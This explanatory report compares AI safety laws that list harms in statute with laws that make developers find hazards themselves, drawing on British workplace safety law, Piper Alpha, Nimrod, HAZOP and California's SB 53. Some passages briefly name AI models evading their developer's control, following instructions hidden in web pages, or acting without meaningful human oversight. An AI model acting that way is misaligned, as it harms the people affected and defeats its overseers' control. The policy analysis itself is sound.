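# Requiring AI developers to identify hazards themselves instead of listing harms in statute

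## What is the difference between listing harms and requiring developers to find hazards?

AI safety laws require companies that build powerful AI models to protect the public from the harm those models could do. Legislators can identify the possible harms and their sources themselves, or require developers to do it. A statutory harm list names the dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and developers must guard only against those. A hazard identification duty requires each developer to examine its own models, find whatever is dangerous about them, record it and deal with it. Most laws in force mix the two. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, relies mainly on a list, while industrial safety law in countries such as Britain relies mainly on the duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models combines them.

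### Harm, hazard, risk and omission

The distinction between harms and hazards comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

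A chatbot that gives household advice might sometimes tell people that they can mix bleach with an acidic descaler, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. The harm is lung damage. The hazard is the chatbot's tendency to give that answer. The risk depends on how badly the gas injures people and on three things that ISO/IEC include in probability: how many people ask about cleaning products, how often the bad answer comes up and someone follows it, and whether a warning on the bottle or an open window prevents the injury.

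An omission is a hazard that the company should have identified but didn't, or one that it found and left out of its assessment. For example, the company might have tested its chatbot for rudeness and leaks of personal data without anyone thinking of household chemistry. Or a tester might have seen the chatbot's answer about bleach, and a manager might have cut it from the written assessment. A regulator would prove these two omissions in quite different ways.

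A hazard here is any property, capability or situation that could lead to harm. Engineers sometimes use the word more narrowly, for something harmful in itself, like high voltage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the narrower sense and treats hazards as one class of "risk source" alongside others, such as poor data or confusion over who makes decisions. The broader sense is more useful for AI because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

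In the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so a company that never recognised the bleach problem can certify its chatbot as safe in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI testing. When testers find no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

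### Four decisions that every safety law hands out

Somebody has to decide which outcomes matter: deaths only, or also financial losses, or discrimination. Somebody has to decide which hazards could bring those outcomes about. Then there is the size of each risk to estimate, and finally the question of what the company must do, including how much risk it may leave in place. Risk managers recognise these as stages of their own work, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. (Evaluation and mitigation both belong to the question of what to do.)

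Legislators and regulators can keep any of the four decisions and delegate the rest, and how strict a law is doesn't depend on who finds the hazards. US aviation rules split the decisions in an unusual way. Ziosi and colleagues report that the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets the outcome and a very strict limit on risk, but the manufacturer still has to discover what might make the aircraft fail. A law with a closed list of hazards could be far more lenient if it let each company decide whether a listed risk required action.

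A list of harms and a duty to find hazards differ mainly in who decides which hazards could cause the harm. Drafters of technical standards face the same choice. According to the ISO/IEC guide, they must decide whether their committee will assess "specific and known hazards" or manufacturers will assess hazards they identify themselves.

Legislators can list either harms or hazards. If they require developers to prevent mass deaths, they have specified only the harm, and developers have to work out everything that could cause it. That is close to a duty to identify hazards, provided developers really do have to look for them. If legislators require developers to prevent their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, they have specified the hazard as well.

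### Rules on technology, performance and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out the standard way of sorting regulation, by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and prescribe equipment or methods. Performance-based rules apply to the firm's output, and set a result that it must reach or avoid. Management-based rules apply when the firm plans, and require it to analyse its own operations and write procedures for controlling what it finds.

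Meat regulation is a clear example of requiring companies to find hazards themselves. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but plants sometimes have to ship the meat before the results come back. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its process, identifies the hazards at every stage, chooses points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and records whether it stays within that limit. The department also kept performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

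Coglianese and Lazer also offer a rule of thumb for choosing among these types of rules. Performance rules suit problems where the regulator can easily measure the result. Technology rules suit industries whose firms are similar and change little. The case for management-based rules is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, but only if the regulator can make firms plan seriously and carry out their plans even when doing so costs them money.

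Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI falls into that last category. A fixed rule depends on the regulator already knowing the right actions or outcomes. They give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models, which looks sensible but doesn't stop a model from learning to discriminate from zip codes. Performance rules require a regulator to decide how safe is safe enough, a problem Coglianese raises in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. They work better when AI is part of a product that can be tested. A regulator can put an AI-assisted car brake through the same test as any other brake, but there is no such test for a model that people use for thousands of different purposes.

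A duty to identify hazards is a management-based rule, and usually the core of one. A list of harms determines what a law covers, and legislators can attach a technology, performance or management rule to it, so lists don't belong with technology rules in particular. If the list includes help with biological weapons, a technology rule would make developers install a particular filter. A performance rule would cap how often the model may give dangerous help in a standard test. A management rule would make developers study how their model could help someone make such a weapon and plan accordingly.

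American chemical safety law combines a government list of dangerous chemicals with a requirement that firms identify how accidents could happen. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress directed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to draw up a list of toxic, flammable, reactive and explosive chemicals. A firm that uses more than a specified amount of a listed chemical must analyse each of its processes for what could go wrong.

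A law that requires developers to find hazards need not require them to fix what they find. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the projects often saved firms money, and there is no reason to expect firms to do the same with safeguards that only cost them money.

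### Three draft laws and one surprise

Imagine a legislature that wants to stop AI models from causing mass casualties. Its lawyers bring three drafts.

Draft A contains a closed list of harms. Developers must assess and reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or escapes its developer's control.

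Draft B imposes a duty without listing harms. Developers must take reasonable steps to identify any hazard of their models that could cause mass casualties, keep a record of what they find, and reduce the risks as far as is reasonable.

Draft C keeps the three risks from Draft A and also requires developers to take reasonable steps to search for other hazards that could do comparable harm.

Suppose that two years after the law passes, a developer trains a model that is extraordinarily good at predicting medicine shortages. The developer didn't plan this. Researchers call it an emergent capability, one that arises unexpectedly in training and is hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Drug wholesalers use the model to build agents that buy stock on their own. One afternoon, all the agents predict a shortage of the same antibiotic and buy ahead of it, leaving none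 for hospitals without an agent. Many patients could die, even though nobody has built a weapon, hacked anything or lost control of a model.

Under Draft A, the developer has no duty to look for hazards that aren't on the list. An engineer might spot the problem and the company might act, out of decency or fear of lawsuits, but the statute gives it no reason to look. The duty to assess the hazard begins only after legislators notice it and amend the law, and the amendment takes effect. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Until the amendment takes effect, the regulator has no case because the developer has broken no rule. The regulator's lawyers could argue that the medicine supply is critical infrastructure and that mass buying is an attack on it, but they would probably lose. Afterward,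 the case is easy, because the regulator only has to show that the developer didn't assess a listed hazard. The legislature could shorten the wait by letting an agency update the list.

Draft B requires the developer to search for hazards as soon as the law applies to the model, even if there is no sign of a problem yet. The duty to reduce the risk begins when the developer finds a problem or should have found it.

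The regulator's task is much harder here, because it must show both that the hazard exists and that reasonable steps would have revealed it. The developer can't defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw the capability when the law passed, since it has a finished model to test and the legislators did not. But the danger comes from many agents acting at once, and tests on one copy at a time might never reveal it. If no reasonable search would have found the hazard before release, a developer that missed it has complied with Draft B, and the patients are no better protected than under Draft A. Their best hope is that the duty to search continues after release, so that the developer has to detect the first signs of hoarding.

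How much a regulator can prove also depends on how precisely the rule describes the search that firms must carry out. The Massachusetts rules on toxic chemicals ask firms for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify their options, and the meaning of that phrase is open to long legal dispute. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents sets out detailed steps for assessing hazards, and an inspector can check whether a firm took them. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that too much prescription destroys the flexibility that made the approach attractive.

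If the developer knew about the hazard and left it out, the regulator may be able to prove the case with a single internal message, if it can get hold of it. A shrewder developer would record the hazard but rate it as trivial, so the regulator would have to dispute an estimate instead of proving an omission.

On the three named risks, Draft C puts the regulator in the same position as Draft A does. A developer can't ignore biological weapons just because its own search ranked them low. As under Draft B, the developer has to be searching from the start and has to notice the antibiotic problem. The regulator must prove everything it would under Draft B, and also that the harm would be comparable to the listed ones. The list may make that harder, because courts often read general words that follow a list as covering only things of the same kind, and software buying things in bulk does not much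 resemble a nerve agent. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness, and a safety team with three named risks and one vague instruction may well spend nearly all its time on the three. Still, Coglianese and Crum think specific rules and a general duty can coexist. A regulation might require chatbots to answer requests about self-harm with details of a crisis line, while the developer keeps scanning for problems that no rule mentions.

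### What the choice turns on

The main advantage of a list is certainty. A developer can read Draft A and know what it has to examine, and a judge can tell whether it did. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules give developers more certainty than broad principles and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date. That is a slightly different contrast, but the point also applies to lists.

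Listing harms in statute also keeps a political choice with elected officials. Engineers aren't specially qualified to decide whether an AI law should cover discrimination as well as mass deaths, and voters can't remove a company's safety team. This is a strong argument for letting legislators choose the outcomes, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the hazards, because identifying hazards involves questions of fact, such as whether purchasing agents can empty a hospital pharmacy.

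A duty to find hazards is attractive because it covers dangers nobody wrote down, and continues to do so as models change, without an amendment each time. Coglianese and Crum mention a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds more than 1,000 AI risks. No legislature is going to enact a list that long, and even that list might omit the antibiotic problem. Critics make the same complaint about both designs. Schuett and colleagues say that specific rules encourage box-ticking, while Coglianese fears that required risk assessments can decay into "rote paperwork exercises".

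Schuett and colleagues propose that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, under close oversight. They acknowledge that this rests on assumptions, including that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge a company's own practices. They concede that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

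The choice between listing harms in statute and requiring developers to find hazards depends on knowledge, incentives and outside challenge. For the medicine model, this means asking whether the developer would have seen the danger sooner than a legislator or anyone else outside the company, and whether it would have wanted to look while wholesalers were waiting to buy. It also means asking whether a regulator could have found out and acted if the developer had not looked, or had looked and kept quiet.

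## How do goal-setting safety regimes work, and how many hazards do companies find under them?

Britain has required employers to look for the hazards of their own work for half a century, long enough to judge how well they do it. British workplace safety law is mostly goal-setting, meaning that Parliament states the safety result it wants and each company chooses the means and justifies them. Parliament adopted this design in the 1970s, after more than a century of detailed rules that the government couldn't keep up to date.

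### Why Robens rejected detailed rules

The British government asked Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry for most of the 1960s, to review the law on safety at work. In 1972 his committee counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them, and called this "too much law of the wrong type", according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, a retrospective written fifty years later. New regulations under the factory and shop laws took an average of five years from first draft to final text, and one took fifteen. The committee wanted a system that would "look to future possibilities as well as to past experience".

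Robens had direct experience of a gap in safety rules. In 1966, while he chaired the National Coal Board, a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Mining law was very detailed, but the inquiry found that neither legislation nor the mines inspectorate had guided the Board on waste heaps. Parliament passed an act on them in 1969. The case also raises doubts about leaving companies to identify hazards, because the Board had been free to look for this one itself and still had no policy on waste heaps.

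The old law, which had developed industry by industry, also left out between 5 and 8 million workers, according to Sirrs (2016) in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*. Even where the law applied, there were few inspectors to enforce it. In a 1973 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, one speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each.

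The committee's most disputed claim was that apathy caused most accidents at work, and that detailed law made the apathy worse because managers and workers came to regard safety as the government's job. The evidence for this was never strong. The argument about speed doesn't depend on it, and matters most for AI because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, which would make a five-year wait more serious than the nuisance it was for factory inspectors.

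### What the 1974 Act put in their place

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of employees. Section 3 extends the duty to members of the public whom the business might endanger. Section 6 requires companies that design or make equipment for use at work to carry out any necessary research to discover the risks their products may create, and then to remove or reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

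"Reasonably practicable" has a settled meaning, which comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take. A company may refuse the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In symbols, the company must take the precaution unless C > k × B, where C is the value of the money, time and trouble, B is the value of the harm prevented, and k is a number greater than one that the courts have never fixed.

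Suppose a machine guard would cut a worker's chance of death by 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The benefit is 20 × 1/10,000 × £2,000,000, or £4,000. A company would have to buy the guard if it cost £5,000 and could safely refuse if it cost £400,000. At £20,000, a refusal could be disputed. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

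Parliament chose the outcomes and set the standard for how much risk may remain, but it left employers to identify the hazards and estimate the risks. This leaves a weakness at the start of the process, because employers can't estimate the risk from a hazard that nobody has identified.

Later regulations, in force since 1993, explicitly require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to workers and the public, and to review it when there is reason to think it is out of date. Employers with five or more staff must write down the significant findings. The assessment doesn't have to cover every risk. The regulator tells employers to concentrate on significant risks and to consult obvious sources such as suppliers' manuals, and it doesn't expect them to anticipate unforeseeable risks. A bakery can easily meet that standard, but if a similar law applied to a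 developer whose model had acquired an unexpected capability, most of the litigation would be about whether the risk was foreseeable.

Britain still has detailed rules on some hazards, such as asbestos, and the 1974 Act also provides for codes of practice. A company may depart from a code, but if it is taken to court, it must show that it complied with the law in some other way.

### Piper Alpha and the duty to show that the search was complete

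For most employers, nobody checks the risk assessment until an inspector visits or something goes wrong. Offshore oil is an exception because of the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea. The night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework for maintenance. Gas condensate escaped through a loosely fitted cover and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline while Piper Alpha burned, and 167 men died.

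Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, but Cullen thought the visit was too superficial to be a useful test of its safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough for its intended use. Large onshore chemical plants already had to produce something similar. Parliament made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992, and the current regulations date from 2015.

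These regulations require the operator to demonstrate that it has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident", evaluated the risks, and taken, or will take, measures to control them. The statutory definition of "major accident" lists fires, explosions, loss of control of a well, releases of dangerous substances, serious structural damage and failures of divers' life support. It also covers any other event at work that kills or seriously injures five or more people, and major environmental incidents that result from such events. Parliament therefore listed the accidents, using the five-casualty category to cover those the drafters did not foresee, and left operators to find whatever might cause them.

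The word "all" is much stronger than "suitable and sufficient", and strictly speaking no operator can satisfy it. An operator can show that it used a sensible method, involved competent people and followed up what they found, but it can't show that it has found every hazard. Writers of safety cases for British military aircraft face the same difficulty. In a worked example in their manual, the UK government's *MASSC*, a claim that flying orders are "written to mitigate hazards" rests on an assumption that someone has identified all the credible hazards. *MASSC* labels this as an assumption and tells the writer to justify it elsewhere in the safety case.

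The offshore duty has force because a new production platform may not operate until the regulator accepts its operator's safety case. The operator must submit the case at least six months before starting work, get acceptance again for any major change, and review the whole case at least every five years. Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with the operator's approach to finding and controlling hazards. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains legally responsible.

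Requiring the regulator's acceptance moves the burden of proof to the operator. Under Draft B, the regulator had to prove that the developer's search fell short. A regulator that decides on acceptance can point to a thin chapter on, say, ship collisions and refuse to let the platform start until the operator improves it. The regulator can refuse because of doubts alone, but its staff must be skilled enough to spot the real weaknesses.

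American regulators have found goal-setting regimes hard to staff. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government added a management rule to its many technical ones, requiring offshore operators to formally analyze their hazards. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 National Academies study by an expert committee, reports that the regulator's roughly 120 inspectors carried out more than 20,000 inspections in 2016, usually in visits of a few hours, working from a standard list of possible violations. They could check that a warning sign was yellow with black lettering, but judging whether a company had an adequate method for finding all its significant hazards took a deep understanding of offshore work, which their job had not previously demanded. The agency also had trouble hiring engineers because industry paid so much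 more, and an AI regulator would find staffing even harder.

### One hazard and operability study, step by step

The best-known method for identifying hazards in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. Other industries have adopted it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* covers HAZOP in an appendix, alongside brainstorming and a method that starts from the ways each component can fail.

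A HAZOP is a structured meeting in which a leader, a note-taker and people who design, run and maintain the plant work through a detailed drawing of it. They divide the drawing into sections and, for each one, write down the intent, meaning what is supposed to happen there. They then choose a quantity that matters, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and combine it with each of a short list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. Each combination describes a possible departure from the intent. The team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If they aren't, the team assigns someone to follow up.

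In the plant room of a public swimming pool, for example, a large pump sends filtered water back to the pool through a pipe. Two small pumps inject chemicals into that pipe, one for bleach to disinfect the water and one for acid to correct its balance. The intent for this section of pipe is a steady flow of water that dilutes both chemicals before they meet. If they meet undiluted, they give off chlorine gas, like the bleach and descaler in the household example. A team working on flow might produce these notes.

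| Guide word | Departure from the intent | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water in the pipe | The main pump trips while the small pumps keep running | Bleach and acid meet undiluted, and the restart pushes chlorine gas into the pool | Fit a switch that stops both small pumps when the water stops |
| Less | Too little water | A clogged filter | Weaker dilution and possibly some gas | Set the switch to act at low flow as well |
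| More | Too much acid | A sensor drifts | The water irritates skin and eyes | Add a second sensor and an alarm |
| Reverse | Water runs backward | The pool is higher than the plant room, and the main pump stops | Treated water drains back toward the chemical tanks | Fit a one-way valve and test it every year |
| Other than | Acid in the bleach tank | A delivery driver connects the hose to the wrong tank | A large release of gas in the plant room | Fit couplings of different shapes |

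The team then moves on to temperature or concentration, and later to the next section of the drawing. The work is slow and rather dull, but going through every case forces people to consider ones they would have skipped. The guide words help only if the team has the relevant knowledge. The team recognizes "no flow" as a hazard only because someone at the table knows what bleach and acid do together, and "other than" makes them think of the delivery driver only if someone has heard of it happening.

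The method therefore relies on a known design, known ways of failing and a history of accidents. A frontier model does not adequately meet any of these conditions.

A guide word describes a departure from what a part is meant to do. "Less flow" has a definite meaning for a pipe in the swimming pool because the drawing gives every pipe a purpose. A frontier model has a specification for its training and its intended behaviour, but its internal workings are billions of numbers that the training process set. No engineer assigned a purpose to each number, so there is no equivalent question to ask about one layer of a neural network.

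A maintenance engineer can list most of the ways that equipment fails, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking. Developers know some of the ways that models fail, such as giving confident wrong answers or following instructions hidden in a web page. But models also surprise their developers, and the worrying hazards often involve a model being too good at something, such as chemistry, which isn't a risk with pumps and valves.

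AI developers also have only a short history to learn from. A UK government procedure for defence projects lists sources a team may use when it first looks for hazards, including checklists, hazard records from earlier projects and the accident history of similar systems already in service. AI developers can use published lists of risks and a growing record of incidents, but much of that record comes from weaker models in different uses. A new frontier model resembles a model from three years earlier far less than a new aircraft resembles the previous one.

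Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006), engineers who compared two sets of hazard identification in a study of safety processes, call it one of the most challenging tasks in safety engineering. They note that some methods seem to work better in particular industries, such as chemical process control. This is a reason to be cautious about applying HAZOP to AI without adapting it.

Part of HAZOP does carry over to AI. Developers design the system around a model in the ordinary way, deciding which accounts an agent can use, what software monitors it and who approves its purchases. A team can go through that design with guide words, asking what happens if the monitor raises no alarm or raises it late, or if the agent places more orders than intended. The team might even catch the hazard in the model that predicts medicine shortages, if someone applied "as well as" to its orders and asked who else would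 be buying. I expect most teams would miss it, because a HAZOP examines one plant at a time and that hazard lies in the behaviour of many.

 

### How many hazards do builders find?

Few researchers have measured the share of hazards that companies identify, because doing so requires a list of the hazards they should have identified. Carter and Smith (2006) came close in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*. They examined method statements from three British construction projects. In these documents, contractors explain how they will do a job and what could go wrong. Carter and Smith compared the hazards in each statement with those it should have contained, based on current knowledge.

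The statements identified at most 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear industry project, 72.8% on a railway project, and 66.5% on a third project, which included general construction. At most 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard they should have.

Those results are more compatible than they may seem, because a company can be good at finding hazards and still miss at least one on nearly every job that has many of them. If a team has a 90% chance of spotting each hazard, independently of the others, its chance of spotting all ten hazards in a job is about 35% (0.9^10). With 25 hazards, it is about 7%. Missing one hazard matters a lot if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

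Builders also had centuries of experience with hazards such as falls from scaffolding, and the industry already knew about the hazards they missed. The percentages are upper bounds on the share of all hazards identified, since a hazard nobody knew about would appear in neither the builder's statement nor the list used to check it. No one can calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model, because no one has such a list for its hazards.

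AI developers would not necessarily do worse than builders at identifying known hazards, because a large developer may spend months testing a model, while a contractor may write a method statement in an afternoon. The nuclear project's higher score is weak evidence that a demanding regulator helps, since the comparison includes only one project from each industry.

### Found, recorded and left open

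A notorious British safety case, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, failed in another way. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression system. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

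The aircraft had a safety case. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The Review's executive summary reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, numbered H73, was in both, and nobody had properly assessed it.

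According to the summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

The process did identify the fatal hazard, in that it appeared on a list as H73. That would have satisfied a law that required only identification, but H73 was still an omission.

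Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a judge's speech to nuclear engineers, sets out the causes. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and few of them knew it existed. Safety cases generally had grown long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Their writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe, and concluded that it was, so Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases".

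Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about rail companies when he investigated the 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The companies had relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and a former inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. The auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, has since added an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings to *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors.

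Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" provided that the people who run the equipment help write them and someone competent challenges the result. Nimrod is a single case, famous because it failed, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. But the failure didn't depend on anything specific to aircraft. An AI developer could record a hazard, mark it for further work and release the model on the grounds that the previous one had caused no disaster. The developer would also have a launch date to meet, and that kind of commercial pressure contributed substantially to the failures of Boeing's 737 MAX.

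A few years of death figures are a weak test of goal-setting regimes, because disasters are rare and can kill many people at once. The National Academies report that offshore accidents killed nearly 4 people a year in the United States between 2009 and 2016, including those who died on Deepwater Horizon. In the British part of the North Sea, where safety cases are required, the average from 2007 to 2015 was about 0.7. However, the American figure includes helicopter crashes and the British figure does not. Two helicopter crashes in 2009 and 2013 killed 20 people travelling from British installations, and adding them brings the British average to about 2.9 a year. Neither average is adjusted for the number of workers. Because deaths are such a limited measure, the National Academies suggest that regulators and companies track near misses and other warning signs, and AI regulators would have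 to do the same.

### Did compulsory planning reduce pollution?

Pollution happens every day, so it gives researchers far more data. The Massachusetts law makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan to use less, and fourteen states adopted laws of this kind in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants and compared changes at the plants under these laws with changes at the others.

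Plants under the planning laws cut their total toxic releases, measured in pounds, by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. This is the best statistical evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when the law doesn't dictate what the plan contains.

Bennear also looked at whether plants reported fewer chemicals, according to a report on the same research by the EPA, the US environmental regulator. This was worth checking because the data came from the plants' own reports to a public register, and a plant can improve its record by reporting less.

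*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 to study softer state programmes, including technical advice, grants, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. None of these obliged a plant to pollute less, but they cut the average plant's annual releases by between 11% and 15%. Fees and penalties worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Bui and Kapon also warn that earlier studies of voluntary programmes often contradict each other, partly because the Clean Air Act already regulated about half of reported releases by weight.

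Bennear's pollution result is encouraging evidence that a duty to plan would get AI developers to work on hazards someone has already named, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they would find new ones. The register covered a government list of chemicals, so plants knew which substances to track and could measure how much escaped. Plants also saved money when they used less of a chemical, because they bought less of it. A developer searching a new model for hazards has no such list, no comparable way to measure them and often no prospect of savings.

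### What the American chemical lists missed

A government list can exempt some companies from searching for hazards, though it may still appeal if companies overlook known hazards and leave others recorded but unresolved. In the United States, the chemical safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote after Bhopal requires a search only from firms that use enough of a listed chemical.

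The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) tested that list against real accidents. The Board searched more than 40 sources for serious American incidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction ran out of control. It found 167, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's rule nor a similar Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule covered.

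OSHA listed 137 hazardous chemicals. It chose 38 of them as reactive because a 1975 publication by the National Fire Protection Association had rated them 3 or 4 for instability, on a scale from 0 to 4. The association had designed the ratings to help emergency crews, and its publication covered only 325 substances. Only 10% of the 167 incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4. About 60% involved chemicals that the association had either not rated or had rated 0, meaning no special hazard. The EPA chose its chemicals for toxicity and flammability, and didn't consider reactivity.

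A longer list would have helped only a little, because reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and the other contents of the tank. Incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the incidents, and a list of single substances can't cover combinations. The Board concluded that lists of chemicals were "an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards.

The lists were also hard to change. OSHA and the EPA investigated a fatal explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995 and recommended that both agencies consider adding more reactive chemicals to the lists. By 2002 neither had done so.

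The study is slightly weaker evidence against the lists than its headline figure suggests. The Board compared more than twenty years of incidents with rules that dated only from 1992 and 1996, so it measured what the lists covered, not whether they prevented accidents. It also didn't count the plants that handled listed chemicals without an accident. If a list prevents accidents with the chemicals on it, unlisted chemicals will make up a larger share of the accidents that remain, so a more effective list will look worse by this measure.

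The study also found that more than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in published literature, which any chemical company could have consulted. The companies the Board surveyed generally didn't use the computer programs available for identifying dangerous combinations. The Board had information about causes for only about 33 incidents, a fifth of the total. Poor practices for identifying hazards or evaluating processes contributed to more than 60% of those. The 1970 workplace safety act already gave American employers a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill, including those from unlisted chemicals. That duty was evidently too vague, or too rarely enforced, to make companies consult the published literature.

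The parallel with AI is closest for lists of hazards. A model's danger also depends on combinations of factors, such as which tools it can use and how many copies are running, so a statute that named particular capabilities could fail as OSHA's list did. A list of harms is less likely to fail this way. For example, a rule covering any reaction that could kill people outside the plant would have covered the incompatible chemicals without naming them.

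The Board recommended that OSHA extend its rule to dangerous combinations and conditions, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off. It also wanted the rule to specify which kinds of source companies must consult and which factors they must consider, including how fast a reaction produces heat or gas and the effect of contaminants. Companies would still identify their own hazards, but they would have to consult the literature to do so. A year later, EHS Today reported, neither agency had decided whether to adopt the recommendations.

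## What do SB 53 and similar US laws list, and what do they leave to the developer?

California's SB 53 centres on a list of three things that an AI model might do in the course of killing people or destroying property, whereas OSHA's list is of substances. The law leaves developers to work out which of a model's abilities would let it do those things. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

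### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Almost every duty in the law depends on the definition of one term. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

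- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. They also excluded risks from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Falls in share prices don't count as property loss, so a model that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would not reach the threshold through that loss.

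A risk has to meet all these conditions at once, which excludes a lot. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, runs the attack itself and does $2 billion of damage to a port. The damage is large enough and comes from a single incident. But the weapons item doesn't mention cyber weapons, and the item on autonomous conduct covers a cyberattack only if no human is meaningfully overseeing the model. The gang is overseeing it, so the risk is probably outside the definition, even though the law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a concern.

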